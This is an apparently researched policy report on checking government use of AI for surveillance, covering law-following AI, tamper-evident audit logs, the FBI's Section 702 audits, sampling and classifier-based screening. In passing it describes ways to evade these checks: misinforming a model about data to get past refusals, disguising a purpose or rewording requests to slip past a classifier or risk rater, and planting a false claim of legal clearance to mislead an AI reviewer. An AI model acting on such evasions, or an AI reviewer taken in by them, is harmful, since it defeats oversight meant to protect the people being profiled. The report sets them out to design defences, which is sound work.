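A more ambitious proposal, law-following AI, would have models refuse to do anything illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes the original version, by O'Keefe and co-authors, in which AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The argument draws on the law for employees and other human agents, who must obey the law whatever their employer tells them. Otherwise an employer could profit from crimes by having someone else commit them. The same reasoning seems to apply to a government that replaces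 officials, who can refuse an illegal order, with software that cannot. Forethought supports the idea but says its advocates still have to work out which laws models should follow, how a model should judge whether an action is likely to break them, and where the requirement should apply.

The main difficulty is that a model rarely has the facts that make a request unlawful. The legality of the rally question may depend on whether a judge has issued a warrant, which the prompt doesn't show. Amodei argues in his memo that a model also cannot determine whether records describe Americans or foreigners, or whether a company's customers agreed to share them, so jailbreaking it can be "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing".

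Before analysing records about people, a model could instead require the analyst to state whose records they are and what legal authority she has, and refuse if she leaves either blank. She could lie, and the model would accept her answer. But an inspector could prove that a logged statement was false much more easily than that a purpose was improper, so the requirement would be useful even if it never stopped anyone, though only where somebody keeps the log.

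Even a perfectly obedient model would be limited by gaps in the law. It would analyse location data bought from a broker, because the government's position is that no law forbids this, and it might accept a secret Justice Department memo as readily as officials did in 2001. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises two further problems. Many laws depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI system, and some acts, such as reading a stranger's public posts, are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A numerical limit, such as the 100 people in the redrafted clause, would be easier to enforce, because software around the model could count the records before passing them on.

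### Models that anyone can download

All of these safeguards depend on the government using a model that a company controls. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an agency can run one on its own computers without the developer knowing. The developer may have attached conditions to the licence, but it has no practical way to find out whether an agency is breaking them.

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the best closed ones, so an agency can probably download much of what it would have had to buy from OpenAI or Anthropic earlier in the year. Surveillance may not even require models that capable. An agency does not need the most capable model in the world to work out from a man's phone records and web history which mosque he attends, and sorting millions of social media posts by political opinion requires even less capability.

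To use the substitute, the agency must supply its own computers and specialists, and American officials may not trust a Chinese model with secret files. The best closed models may also be noticeably better at long unsupervised tasks, such as building and checking a file on every resident of a city. A supplier's refusal to help is therefore still useful, because it can make mass surveillance slower, more expensive or less accurate. But the supplier can truthfully promise only that the government will not spy on the population with that supplier's model, because the government could still use someone else's.

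## Keeping audit logs that cannot be quietly changed

A supplier knows little about what happens on an agency's own computers, so most of the evidence must come from records the government keeps. An audit log records who used a system, when, for what, and under what authority. Officials have always been able to edit such records, lose them or never write them. Cryptography now offers good protection against editing and some against loss, but it does much less to stop officials from leaving entries out.

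### What each entry should record

Few AI tools keep everything an inspector needs. According to the National Law Review, they may not save prompts, outputs and usage logs by default, and some delete or overwrite them quickly. The table shows what a useful log entry might contain in the case of the Pentagon analyst who asked a model which phones had been near each of two political rallies.

| Field | What the entry might hold | Why an inspector needs it |
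|---|---|---|
| User | The analyst's name and office, from her own login | A shared account would hide who asked |
| Time | When the request arrived and when the answer went back | To match the entry with bills and other logs |
| Legal authority | A warrant number, or "purchased data, no warrant" | To check whether the warrant or purchase covers this use |
| Stated purpose | "Find witnesses to the bombing, case 4471" | To compare with the case file |
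| Data sources | The location file, where the agency got it and how many people are in it | The redrafted clause limits the number of people analysed |
| Model version | The exact model and its settings | To run the request again |
| Prompt | Everything the model received, including instructions that the software added | The analyst may never have seen part of it |
| Output | The full answer | To see what the agency learned |
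| Tool actions | Programs the model wrote and ran, and files it opened | A program may do the analysis and leave little trace in the answer |
| Search by name | Whether the request looked for a particular person, and whom | The FBI failed to track all its searches of this kind under Section 702 |

One log entry per request is not enough for an agent, a model that plans a task and carries it out over many steps, often by starting copies of itself to do parts of the job. An official might type one sentence asking who organised a protest at a port, and the agent might take 5,000 steps to answer. Step 3,112 could be an instruction to sort a table by its third column, which looks harmless to anyone who reads only that step.

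Each entry therefore needs the number of the task it belongs to, the number of the step that caused it, and the name of the person who started the task. An inspector who finds a search for a journalist's name can then follow the links back to the official's sentence and forward to whatever the agent did with the result. The links also let the inspector count the people covered by a whole task. If 60 copies of the agent each read the records of 90 different people, no copy passes the redrafted clause's limit of 100, but the task covers 5,400. If the model writes a program that somebody saves, the entry should include a hash of the program, a short code computed from its text, so that an inspector who finds the program elsewhere can trace it to the task that produced it.

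### Keeping the log without building a surveillance store

US records law does not clearly require agencies to keep such a log. Agencies must preserve federal records and may destroy them only on a schedule the National Archives has approved. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued to agencies in August 2026, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt probably becomes a record if staff save it in an agency system and circulate it or use it for official purposes. An audit trail of all employee AI use does not become a record merely because the agency keeps it, but it would if the agency used it in an investigation. Each agency decides for itself which of its AI materials are records. Some products also let users turn off the audit trail.

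The guidance has a sensible purpose, since agencies have never had to keep every rough note and the volume of AI use is enormous. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports more than 3.4 million government users in May under the General Services Administration's AI deals. But the guidance leaves out some of the uses that most need inspection. If an official looks up a former partner and never mentions the answer at work, the agency has not acted on the result, so the result is probably not a record. The audit trail would become a record when somebody investigated the official, but by then it might be gone.

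Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their interactions with AI. Some local governments are stricter. King County, Washington, tells its staff that both prompts and outputs are public records if they relate to county business.

Forethought proposes requiring comprehensive logs of government AI use and designating them as federal records. Designation would stop an agency from deleting the logs at will, but it would not determine how long the agency must keep them. Under the existing schedules, an agency can destroy "transitory" records, those it needs for less than 180 days, as soon as it no longer needs them. The breaches involving the NSA's alert list and MI5's stored data both lasted far longer than 180 days before the court or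 inspector found out. A logging law would need its own retention period, and five years would have covered both cases.

Five years of complete entries would be as sensitive as the archive of prompts that zero data retention prevents suppliers from keeping. The field recording searches by name would also amount to a list of everyone the government had taken an interest in. An official could search the log to find out which reporters a colleague was investigating.

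Splitting the log in two removes much of this risk. The permanent part can store just a hash of each entry, while the text is kept in an encrypted store with a deletion date. For a large data file, the entry can give the file's name and hash instead of a copy. Analysts should have no access to the encrypted store, and the system should log each time an inspector opens an entry.

Names need more care, because anyone with a list of the country's residents could compute the hash of every name and look for matches. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* addresses the same problem in a public directory that lists people's encryption keys by email address. It uses a verifiable random function, which turns an address into a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute, though anyone can check afterwards that the code is right. In an audit log, an inspector investigating one person's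 complaint could ask for that person's code and find every entry about them, while a thief who copied the log could not browse it by name. Valsorda's log never deletes an entry, but if a user asks to leave, the operator stops giving out that user's code, and nobody else can then connect the entries to them.

### How a log can reveal tampering

A hash function turns text of any length into a fixed-length code called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one comma in the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. If an inspector writes down an entry's hash today and the agency hands over an altered entry next year, the inspector can detect the change because the hashes won't match.

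Writing down a hash for every entry would be tedious, so older designs linked the entries in a hash chain. Each link is the hash of the previous link joined to the new entry:

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, Xᵢ is entry number i, and ‖ means placing one text after another. Altering entry 500 changes link 500 and every later link, so the inspector has to remember only the latest link. But to check that a single entry belongs to the chain, the inspector must work through every link from that entry to the end. Crosby and Wallach (2009) pointed out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that this takes 40 million hashes on average in a log of 80 million events. Their prototype used a tree instead and could prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log with about 3 kilobytes of data, where a chain might need 800 megabytes.

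Their design builds on the Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, depends on every entry. The example here uses seven entries and, to keep the arithmetic easy, replaces the real hash function with a toy one that combines two numbers by multiplying the left one by three, adding the right one, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 101. The lowest row holds the hashes of the entries.

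```
                      32
                  /        \
             49                87
           /    \            /    \
        81        8        56      \
       /  \      / \      /  \      \
     12    45   7   88   31   64     20

Entry 1     2   3    4    5    6      7
```

The first pair gives 3 × 12 + 45 = 81. The next gives 3 × 7 + 88 = 109, which leaves a remainder of 8. Entry 7 has no partner, so its hash joins the tree one level higher. At regular intervals the log's operator signs a statement, called a signed tree head, containing the root, the number of entries and the time. The operator cannot disown this statement later.

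An inspector who holds the signed root, 32, can ask for entry 4 and an inclusion proof, which shows that the entry was in the tree. The operator sends the entry with the numbers 7, 81 and 87. The inspector hashes the entry, gets 88, and works up the tree towards the root.

- 7 and 88 give 8.
- 81 and 8 give 49.
- 49 and 87 give 32, which matches the signed root.

If the operator had altered the entry so that its hash was 90, the same steps would have given 10, 51 and 38. The inspector learns nothing about the text of the other six entries.

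A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. When this log had four entries, its root was 49. An inspector who kept that number needs only one more, 87, to check that today's log begins with the same four entries, because 49 and 87 combine to give today's root, 32. With a real hash function, an operator who had rewritten any of the four entries could not find numbers that fit both roots.

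Each extra level doubles the number of entries a tree can hold but adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A tree needs 24 levels to hold 10 million entries, because 23 levels hold only 8,388,608. Proving that one entry is in the log therefore takes about 24 hashes, or 768 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. The same proof in a hash chain of 10 million entries would take about 5 million hashes on average, or 160 megabytes.

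Running such a log takes little computing power. If each of the 3.4 million government users made ten requests a day, one log for the whole government would receive 34 million entries daily. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach recorded 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, or about 150 million a day. Logging agents that take thousands of steps per request would require many more machines, but running those agents would take far more computing power than logging them.

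Certificate Transparency uses nearly the same tree on the public internet. Browsers rely on digital certificates to tell whether a website is genuine, and *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs in which anyone can look for certificates that should not exist. Valsorda writes that such logs are "useless without monitoring". A website's owner can watch for certificates in its name, but a person whom an agency profiles cannot watch a secret log, so someone else has to monitor it for her.

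An operator can also get around the proofs by keeping two internally consistent versions of the log and showing one to the inspector and the other to everyone else. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave the remedy to others. The usual remedy is outside witnesses, each of which remembers the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that the operator has only added entries, while several can expose an operator who shows people different versions.

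Suppose an inspector accepts a tree head only when four of five witnesses have signed it. To get two conflicting versions of the log accepted, the operator needs eight signatures from five witnesses, so at least three witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness never does.

Witnesses see the log's tree head, which contains the root and the number of entries, but need not see the entries. A court, a congressional auditor and a university could witness a classified log without reading any secrets. Someone would have to carry the tree heads out of the classified network, and the agency might object that even the number of entries shows how busy it is. The witnesses must also be independent of one another, because five who all answer to the same president would offer little more protection than one. A Transparency.dev post counts 15 dedicated witness devices in trusted hands, but a single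 team is behind that network, and the post calls for more independent operators.

### Entries that nobody made

These methods protect an entry only once it is in the log. Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever submits an event does so correctly, and their proofs cannot reveal an event that nobody submitted. The managers of MINARET kept the programme's reports out of the NSA's regular files, so they did not need to alter those files. If the files had been a tamper-evident log, it would have passed every test. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) accept the same limit for their own design in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, writing that technology alone cannot make a log correspond to real events.

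The best partial remedy is to make logging a condition of getting an answer from the model. Certificate Transparency aims for browsers to eventually refuse any unlogged certificate, which gives the companies that issue certificates a strong reason to log them all. An agency could do something similar with a gateway, a single server through which every request to the model must pass.

1. The analyst's program sends the gateway her request, her legal authority and her purpose.
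2. The gateway writes an entry and gets a signed receipt from the log.
3. The model's server checks the receipt and refuses any request without one.
4. The gateway logs the output and the tool actions before it releases the answer.

The analyst could still lie about her purpose, but she could not use this copy of the model without leaving a log entry. The gateway does not cover models that the agency runs elsewhere, and its operators might switch off the check.

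An inspector can look for missing entries by comparing the log with records that someone else keeps for another purpose, such as a supplier's billing records. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and cloud companies charge for the time their machines run. Even a supplier that keeps no prompts has to measure use in order to bill for it. If an office's log for one month accounts for 9.2 billion tokens and the supplier billed it for 10 billion, the log is missing 8 per cent of the use, and the office has to explain why.

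Smaller gaps are weaker evidence, because failed requests and differences in counting also produce them. An inspector who ignored gaps below 1 per cent would overlook up to 100 million tokens a month at this office. If a model needs 2,000 tokens to read one person's file, that is enough to read the files of 50,000 people. The comparison is therefore best at detecting an agency that leaves out a large part of its use.

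Hardware attestation helps an inspector check whether the people who run the gateway are using the approved software. When the server starts, a chip inside it hashes the software being loaded and signs the hash with a secret key. The inspector then compares this hash with that of the approved gateway software. A match is evidence that the server is running the version that logs every request. But anyone with physical control of the server may be able to extract the key or otherwise make the chip sign false statements, which is a serious weakness when the government being checked controls the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state.

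Research on international AI agreements has produced ways to check a log against the computing it records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates confirming that declared uses are what the state says they are from confirming that there are no undeclared ones. To check a declared use, an inspector could give a logged prompt to the same version of the model, on computers that both sides trust, and see whether it produces the logged output. This could expose an agency that had replaced a real prompt in the log with a harmless one. But a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the log must record the settings, and engineers must control the remaining sources of variation.

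Rerunning work also supports what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks part of it, and the centre then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. Baker and colleagues would add devices outside the chips, such as network taps that compare the traffic between chips with the declared work, and sensors that measure power use. An agency would find it harder to falsify these devices' readings than a log it writes itself.

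These methods are poorly suited to detecting surveillance because their designers were looking for much larger workloads. Baker and colleagues consider uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. Reading 2,000 tokens about each of two million residents takes 4 billion tokens. At an assumed speed of 5,000 tokens a second, one chip would finish in about nine days, which could easily go unnoticed in a large data centre's accounts. Most of the methods also need years more development, according to Scher and Thiergart. They add that physical access can often replace advanced technology, which may be more useful to a domestic inspector. If the government grants access, an inspector who can enter the data centre and count the machines relies less on data from the chips.

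### Proving facts to the public without opening the log

An inspector may accept a log that the public will never read, but the public then has to trust the inspector. An agency can reduce the need for that trust by proving specific facts about the log while keeping its entries secret.

The operator can store a figure beside each hash in the tree, a simple method that Crosby and Wallach call Merkle aggregation. Suppose the seven tasks logged in the earlier example analysed the records of 3, 40, 12, 96, 8, 1 and 25 people. Each branch stores the larger of the two figures below it, so the left half of the tree shows 96, the right half 25 and the root 96. If an inspector asks for every task that covered more than 50 people, the operator can skip the right half, because its figure is 25, and open only the path to entry 4. The inspector can check that the operator left out no logged task above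 50. The agency could also publish the root figure to support a claim that no task had passed 100, though outsiders would still need someone to check that the operator had copied the larger figure up correctly at each branch.

The same technique makes deletion safer. If each branch stores the latest deletion date of the entries below it, the operator can discard old entries, keep their hashes, and prove that it deleted nothing early.

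Frankle and colleagues at MIT went further with a system for secret court orders. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act lets US investigators use court orders to obtain people's data from technology companies. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, said that judges often seal these orders temporarily and then forget them. He proposed attaching a public cover sheet to each order. There had also been outright abuse. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor on charges of forging judges' signatures to eavesdrop on a love interest for about a year.

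The system relies on commitments, which fix a document's contents without revealing them. To commit to a document m, such as a court order, a judge adds a long random string ω, which stops outsiders from guessing the contents, and publishes the hash c = H(m ‖ ω). When the judge later releases m and ω, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the document is the original. The parties post their commitments to a public ledger that nobody can edit.

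1. The judge posts a commitment to the order, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The investigators post a commitment to the request they send the company, with a proof that it matches the judge's order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that the order covers all of it.
4. Anyone can check the proofs, and when the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment.

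The proofs in the middle two steps are zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a reader that a statement is true without revealing why. To show that a request names the same email account as an order, the investigators prove that they know an address m and two random strings, ω₁ and ω₂, such that H(m ‖ ω₁) is the judge's commitment and H(m ‖ ω₂) is their own. The reader learns that the two addresses match but not what they are. If identifying the order would reveal too much, the investigators can prove that their request matches one of as many as 1,000 orders without showing which. Someone with a forged order could not produce a valid proof, because no judge would have posted a matching commitment.

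The courts can also publish statistics that no court could compile alone. Each judge splits a number into shares that look random, one for each of the 12 regional appeals courts, and even 11 shares together reveal nothing about the number. With three courts instead of 12, a judge who had issued 14 orders might send them 40, −61 and 35, which add up to 14. A colleague with 9 orders might send −22, 50 and −19. Each court adds the two shares it received, and the results are 18, −11 and 16. These add up to 23, the correct total, but no court has learned either judge's number.

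Frankle and colleagues built working versions and measured them on a computer with 16 processor cores.

| Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Size of one proof | 287 bytes |
| Creating a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that a request matches one particular order | A few milliseconds |
| Checking that a request matches one of 1,000 orders | About a third of a second |
| Adding up figures from 300 judges, all taking part equally | Nearly 8 minutes |
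| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges through 12 appeals courts | Less than 20 seconds |

The last figure leaves out the time the judges need to send their shares. Counting how many judges exceeded a threshold was much slower, taking tens of minutes for large groups. The tests of the statistics used random data, with one computer playing all the courts, so they show that the mathematics is fast enough but not whether hundreds of courthouses would run it reliably. Setting up the proofs also requires secret random numbers that somebody must then destroy, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several respected institutions do this together, which is safe as long as at least one of them is honest.

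Collusion between investigators and a company is harder to detect than misconduct by one of them. If investigators lie to a company, the company can see it and tell the judge, and investigators can report a company that fails to post. But if both agree to post nothing, the ledger won't reveal it. Frankle and colleagues rely on the trial judge to catch this, since the judge can demand the paperwork when prosecutors bring the data to court. Intelligence agencies seldom take what they learn to court, so that safeguard would rarely apply to them. The design also depends on judges to post every order, and AI use under an "any lawful use" contract often involves no judge.

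Goldwasser and Park had already proposed using such proofs for the FISA court in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, and Frankle and colleagues list that court as a natural extension of their system. An agency's AI log could use the same tools. An outside official who approved a search for a named person would post a commitment to the approval, and the agency would prove that each logged search matched a posted commitment. Every month, the agency could publish the number of searches and prove that it matched the log. It could also prove that no task had analysed more than 100 people without an exception, because a computer can compare a number with a limit. It could not prove that it had followed a rule like the Department of Homeland Security's ban on "improper" monitoring, because that rule sets no limit a computer can check.

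## Checking the logs: samples, automated screening and false alarms

Even if an agency's log can't be altered, inspectors still have to check it, and a log of millions of AI sessions is too long to read in full. They can read a random sample or use software to choose which sessions to read. The closest working precedent is the Justice Department's audit of FBI searches of Section 702 data.

### The audits of FBI searches

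Anyone at the FBI who searches Section 702 data must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and design the search to avoid bringing up other material. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division check whether searches comply with these rules, but they cannot log in to the FBI's search system. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), the lawyers work from logs the FBI sends them every week, and they email the person who ran a search if the log leaves something unclear. The FBI's own auditors review many of the same searches.

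Until the summer of 2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, so staff often searched it by accident. They could also run thousands of names as one batch with a single justification. They used this to look up more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and people arrested during the protests of 2020. Anchorage Daily News (2023) reported that a FISA court opinion made public in May 2023 described nearly 300,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2021. CDT's *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023) quotes the court as calling the problems "persistent and widespread" and complaining that FBI staff, "sometimes at the management level", had insisted that improper searches were proper.

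The FBI and Congress changed the rules in stages.

- **June to August 2021:** The FBI's systems began leaving out Section 702 data unless the user opted in. Staff also needed a lawyer's approval for any batch of 100 or more searches, and from September 2023 for every batch.
- **Autumn 2021:** Staff had to write down the facts behind each search for a US person, where they had previously been able to pick a reason from a menu. From September 2023 they had to do this before running the search, because some had found ways to read the results without giving a reason.
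- **March 2022:** The FBI's deputy director had to approve searches about politicians, political groups and journalists.
- **April 2024:** Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for a US person, except where life was at risk. It gave the Justice Department 180 days to audit each one, a duty it set to end by April 2026.

The FBI counted almost 3 million searches for US persons in the year to November 2021, 119,383 the following year and 5,518 in 2024. A single investigation of foreign hackers had inflated the 2021 figure. The share of searches that failed the three tests also fell.

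| Period of the searches | Who checked | Number checked | Share that failed the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | FBI auditors | 2,159 | 18% |
| 2021 | Justice Department lawyers | A sample | 9.4% |
| July 2021 to March 2022 | FBI auditors | 558 | 4% |
| 2022 | Justice Department lawyers | A sample | 3.1% |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | Justice Department lawyers | 9,089, every search labelled as being for a US person | 0.7% |

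Of the 9,089 searches in the last row, 127 broke some rule, for an overall compliance rate of 98.6 per cent. Only 68 of the 127 failed one of the three tests. The user had mistyped the search term in 37 of those, searched too broadly in 13, and lacked enough facts to justify the search in 18. The inspector general's staff relied on the lawyers' verdicts and did not review individual searches.

The earlier rates are less reliable because they came from samples. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by the federal privacy watchdog's staff, explains that the lawyers usually visited twenty to thirty FBI offices and reviewed searches from short periods. Between December 2023 and May 2024, 5.29 per cent of the searches they reviewed broke a rule. Excluding one analyst who had misunderstood the rules,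 the figure was 1.61 per cent. Even a low rate can mean many improper searches. CDT calculates that FBI staff ran more than 8,000 in 2022, or over 20 a day.

### Searches that never reached the log

The 98.6 per cent rate covers only searches that the FBI logged and labelled as for a US person. The FBI's main search system also had a filter that let staff open a foreign target's messages, pick someone from a list of the target's contacts, and read that person's messages. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so the system did not record each use or prompt staff for the approval and written reason that a search for a US person requires.

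The Justice Department's lawyers learned of the filter in about August 2024 and told the FISA court. They decided that using it counted as a search. According to the inspector general, the filter is one of several functions that the lawyers have found to cause violations. They sometimes found these functions by watching FBI staff use the system. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it later that year, after changing the system to record each use.

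Analysts disagree about how much the episode matters. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes the filter as a way to narrow the results of an earlier search, and says officials did not originally regard its use as a separate search. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board think the risk to privacy was probably minimal, because the filter mostly showed messages that the first search had already found. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* says, however, that the true number of searches in 2024 and 2025 and the true compliance rate are unknown.

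The filter probably exposed few messages that staff could not already open. But a good reason to read a foreign target's messages may not justify singling out an American who wrote to him, and the rules on searches for US persons exist to make staff justify that step. Because the system kept no records, nobody can now find out how often staff singled out Americans without a justification.

The problem may have continued. The American Prospect (2026), citing the New York Times, says the FISA court renewed the Section 702 programme on 17 March 2026 but objected to tools that agencies use to process the raw data. The Brennan Center, also relying on press reports, says the FBI had been using a similar filter and the NSA and CIA had tools like it. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026) reports that the government would challenge the ruling. The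 opinion is still secret. The privacy group EPIC sued for its release on 24 November, and Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that withholding it breaks the law.

Mislabelled searches left a smaller gap in these checks. The Justice Department checks every search that FBI staff label as for a US person, but only samples the rest. In one set of 10,667 searches labelled as for foreigners, its lawyers found 64 that were for US persons. In an earlier case, an employee had used the wrong label to read the results without writing a justification.

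An agency that uses AI will face both problems. Suppose an AI office assistant gains a feature that automatically compiles a profile of everyone who emails an official. The official hasn't typed a prompt, so the agency might not count this as using AI on those people. Inspectors should therefore occasionally watch staff at work and sample the sessions an agency labels as harmless.

### How many sessions to read

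Suppose an agency's staff run 10 million AI sessions a year. A session here means one task with all its prompts, answers and tool actions. If a fraction f of the sessions break the agency's promise, and an inspector reads n sessions chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fraction f of sessions are violations, the chance that a random sample of n sessions contains none is (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1 session in 10,000 is a violation, an inspector who reads 3,000 sessions has only a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one. A 95 per cent chance requires reading about 30,000 sessions, which would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. The FBI's internal audit unit for national security had six people during the inspector general's review, and a team of that size would need about five months.

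If the inspector reads a random sample of 3,000 sessions and finds no violations, the true rate could still be about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a sample of this size would contain no violations about 5 per cent of the time, so the inspector can rule out only higher rates with 95 per cent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of sessions read gives roughly this limit. In 10 million sessions, 0.1 per cent is 10,000 violations, so an agency could truthfully announce that inspectors had found nothing wrong in 3,000 sessions even if its staff had broken the promise thousands of times. Similarly, the FISA court welcomed the FBI's improvement in 2023 but noted that the lawyers could examine only a fraction of the searches and might have missed serious violations.

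The formula works only if the inspector draws sessions from the whole agency. To check searches labelled as being for foreigners, the Justice Department's lawyers planned to visit four large FBI offices every other year and the others every three or four years. Suppose an agency has 50 offices and all the violations happen in one of them. An inspector who visits 20 offices has a 40 per cent chance of visiting that one, however carefully the inspector reads.

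Counting sessions also gives the same weight to a question about one person and an analysis of a whole city. Financial auditors handle a similar problem by sampling individual dollars, which makes them more likely to pick large transactions. An inspector could sample people in the same way. Suppose the year's sessions cover 50 million people in total, counting someone again each time a session includes them, and one session covers 2 million. If the inspector picks 100 of these 50 million entries at random and reads the sessions they belong to, the chance of finding the big session is 98 per cent. If the inspector picks 100 sessions at random instead, the chance is 1 in 100,000. Sampling people depends on the log correctly recording how many people each session covers.

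Software can check a numerical limit in every session, so inspectors need samples mainly for rules about purpose, such as the ban on selecting people by their political opinions.

### Letting software choose what to read

A classifier can score all 10 million sessions and flag the suspicious ones for a person to read. Suppose 1,000 sessions are violations, and the classifier flags 90 per cent of them but also 1 per cent of the innocent sessions.

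| | Violations | Innocent sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 99,990 | 100,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,899,010 | 9,899,110 |
| All sessions | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than 1 per cent of the flags are real violations, even though the classifier judges about 99 per cent of all sessions correctly. Innocent sessions outnumber violations by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

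The flags are still very useful for choosing which sessions to read. An inspector who reads 500 flagged sessions at random has about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, and will find four or five on average. With 500 sessions chosen at random from the whole log, the chance of finding at least one is 5 per cent. But a flag is very poor evidence against the person who ran the session, because almost all flagged sessions contain no violation.

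Treating flags as accusations could deter staff from running legitimate searches. FBI staff told the inspector general about "audit fatigue", and some used the phrase "FISA jail" for what happened to colleagues who ran improper searches. Several officials worried that staff had stopped running searches that might reveal a threat. The evidence for this is weak, since nobody has studied why the number of searches fell, and none of the interviewed staff who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves. But the problem would be much bigger at an agency with 99,990 false alarms a year if a lawyer emailed staff about each one. Inspectors should resolve as many flags as they can from the log and the case file before contacting anyone.

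### When the violator disguises the purpose

The 90 per cent figure would come from tests on known examples. An analyst who wants a list of the president's opponents can make her requests look different from those examples by giving her purpose as "find witnesses to the bombing", or by splitting the job into routine-looking tasks. The next table changes only the share of violations that the classifier flags.

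| Share of violations flagged | Real violations among the flags | Chance that 500 random flags include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 99% |
| 50% | 500 | 92% |
| 5% | 50 | 22% |
| 1% | 10 | 5% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% |

If the classifier flags only 1 per cent of disguised violations, the same rate as for innocent sessions, the inspector does no better than with a random sample. Below 1 per cent, the inspector does worse, because violations are rarer among the flagged sessions than in the logs as a whole.

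An inspector who reads 500 flags and finds no violations cannot tell whether the agency has committed none or the classifier has missed them. The 90 per cent figure does not help the inspector decide if nobody has tested the classifier on disguised cases.

Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions can expose a classifier that misses every violation, but it is an inefficient way to measure one that works fairly well. If the classifier misses every violation, about 1 unflagged session in 10,000 is a violation, and reading 30,000 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If it misses only a tenth of them, an inspector would have to read almost 300,000 for the same chance.

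Inspectors can also check facts that are harder to disguise than a purpose. The case number the analyst gave should match a real bombing case opened before her session, and the people she looked up should have some connection to that case. FBI auditors do a simpler check of this kind when they compare the terms staff searched for with the terms a lawyer approved.

### AI reviewers

A language model could read every session in full and compare it with the case file. If the average session is 20,000 tokens long, the year's sessions would total 200 billion tokens. At 5,000 tokens a second per chip, 100 chips would finish in less than five days. Human reviewers spending ten minutes on each session would need more than 800 years of working time. Forethought argues that human oversight will struggle to keep up with the speed of AI, and wants governments to try using AI systems to examine the records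 of other AI systems.

In 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended that the FBI explore machine learning to help with its audits. Congress then ordered a study of software that could check compliance in nearly real time, and the Director of National Intelligence delivered the study in July 2025. The FBI's main search system may be too old for such tools. Staff described it to the inspector general as "antiquated" and "brittle".

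The FBI's auditors also developed a training tool called Query Assistant, which they planned to launch in August 2025. It rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk and explains what might be wrong with it. One witness doubted that the ratings were accurate and feared that staff would rely on them too much. Such a tool could help staff avoid mistakes, but a dishonest analyst could keep rewording a request until the rating dropped. An inspector's AI reviewer should therefore be a separate system that the agency's staff cannot use to test requests in advance.

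An AI reviewer could also greatly reduce the number of flags. Suppose one rereads all 100,890 flagged sessions with the same error rates as the classifier, catching 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would keep 810 violations and about 1,000 innocent sessions, so about 45 per cent of the remaining flags would be real. But this assumes the two systems make unrelated mistakes. If both are versions of the same model, a disguise that gets past the first will probably get past the second.

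Analysts may also try to mislead the reviewer through their prompts. One could write that the agency's lawyers had already cleared the task, and a model reviewer might treat the claim as true. The reviewer should accept an approval only if it appears in a separate record that the analyst cannot edit.

If the agency supplies the reviewer, it can choose a lenient one or adjust the settings until the number of flags looks acceptable. The company that supplies the agency's model would also be a poor choice to provide the reviewer, because it has an interest in keeping the agency as a customer and its reviewer may miss the same problems as the model. The inspector should choose a model from a different company, run it on computers that the agency does not control, and record a hash of the approved version so that any substitution can be detected.

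### Testing reviewers with planted cases

The inspector can measure how well a classifier, an AI reviewer or a person detects violations by planting invented ones among the real sessions, a method known as seeding.

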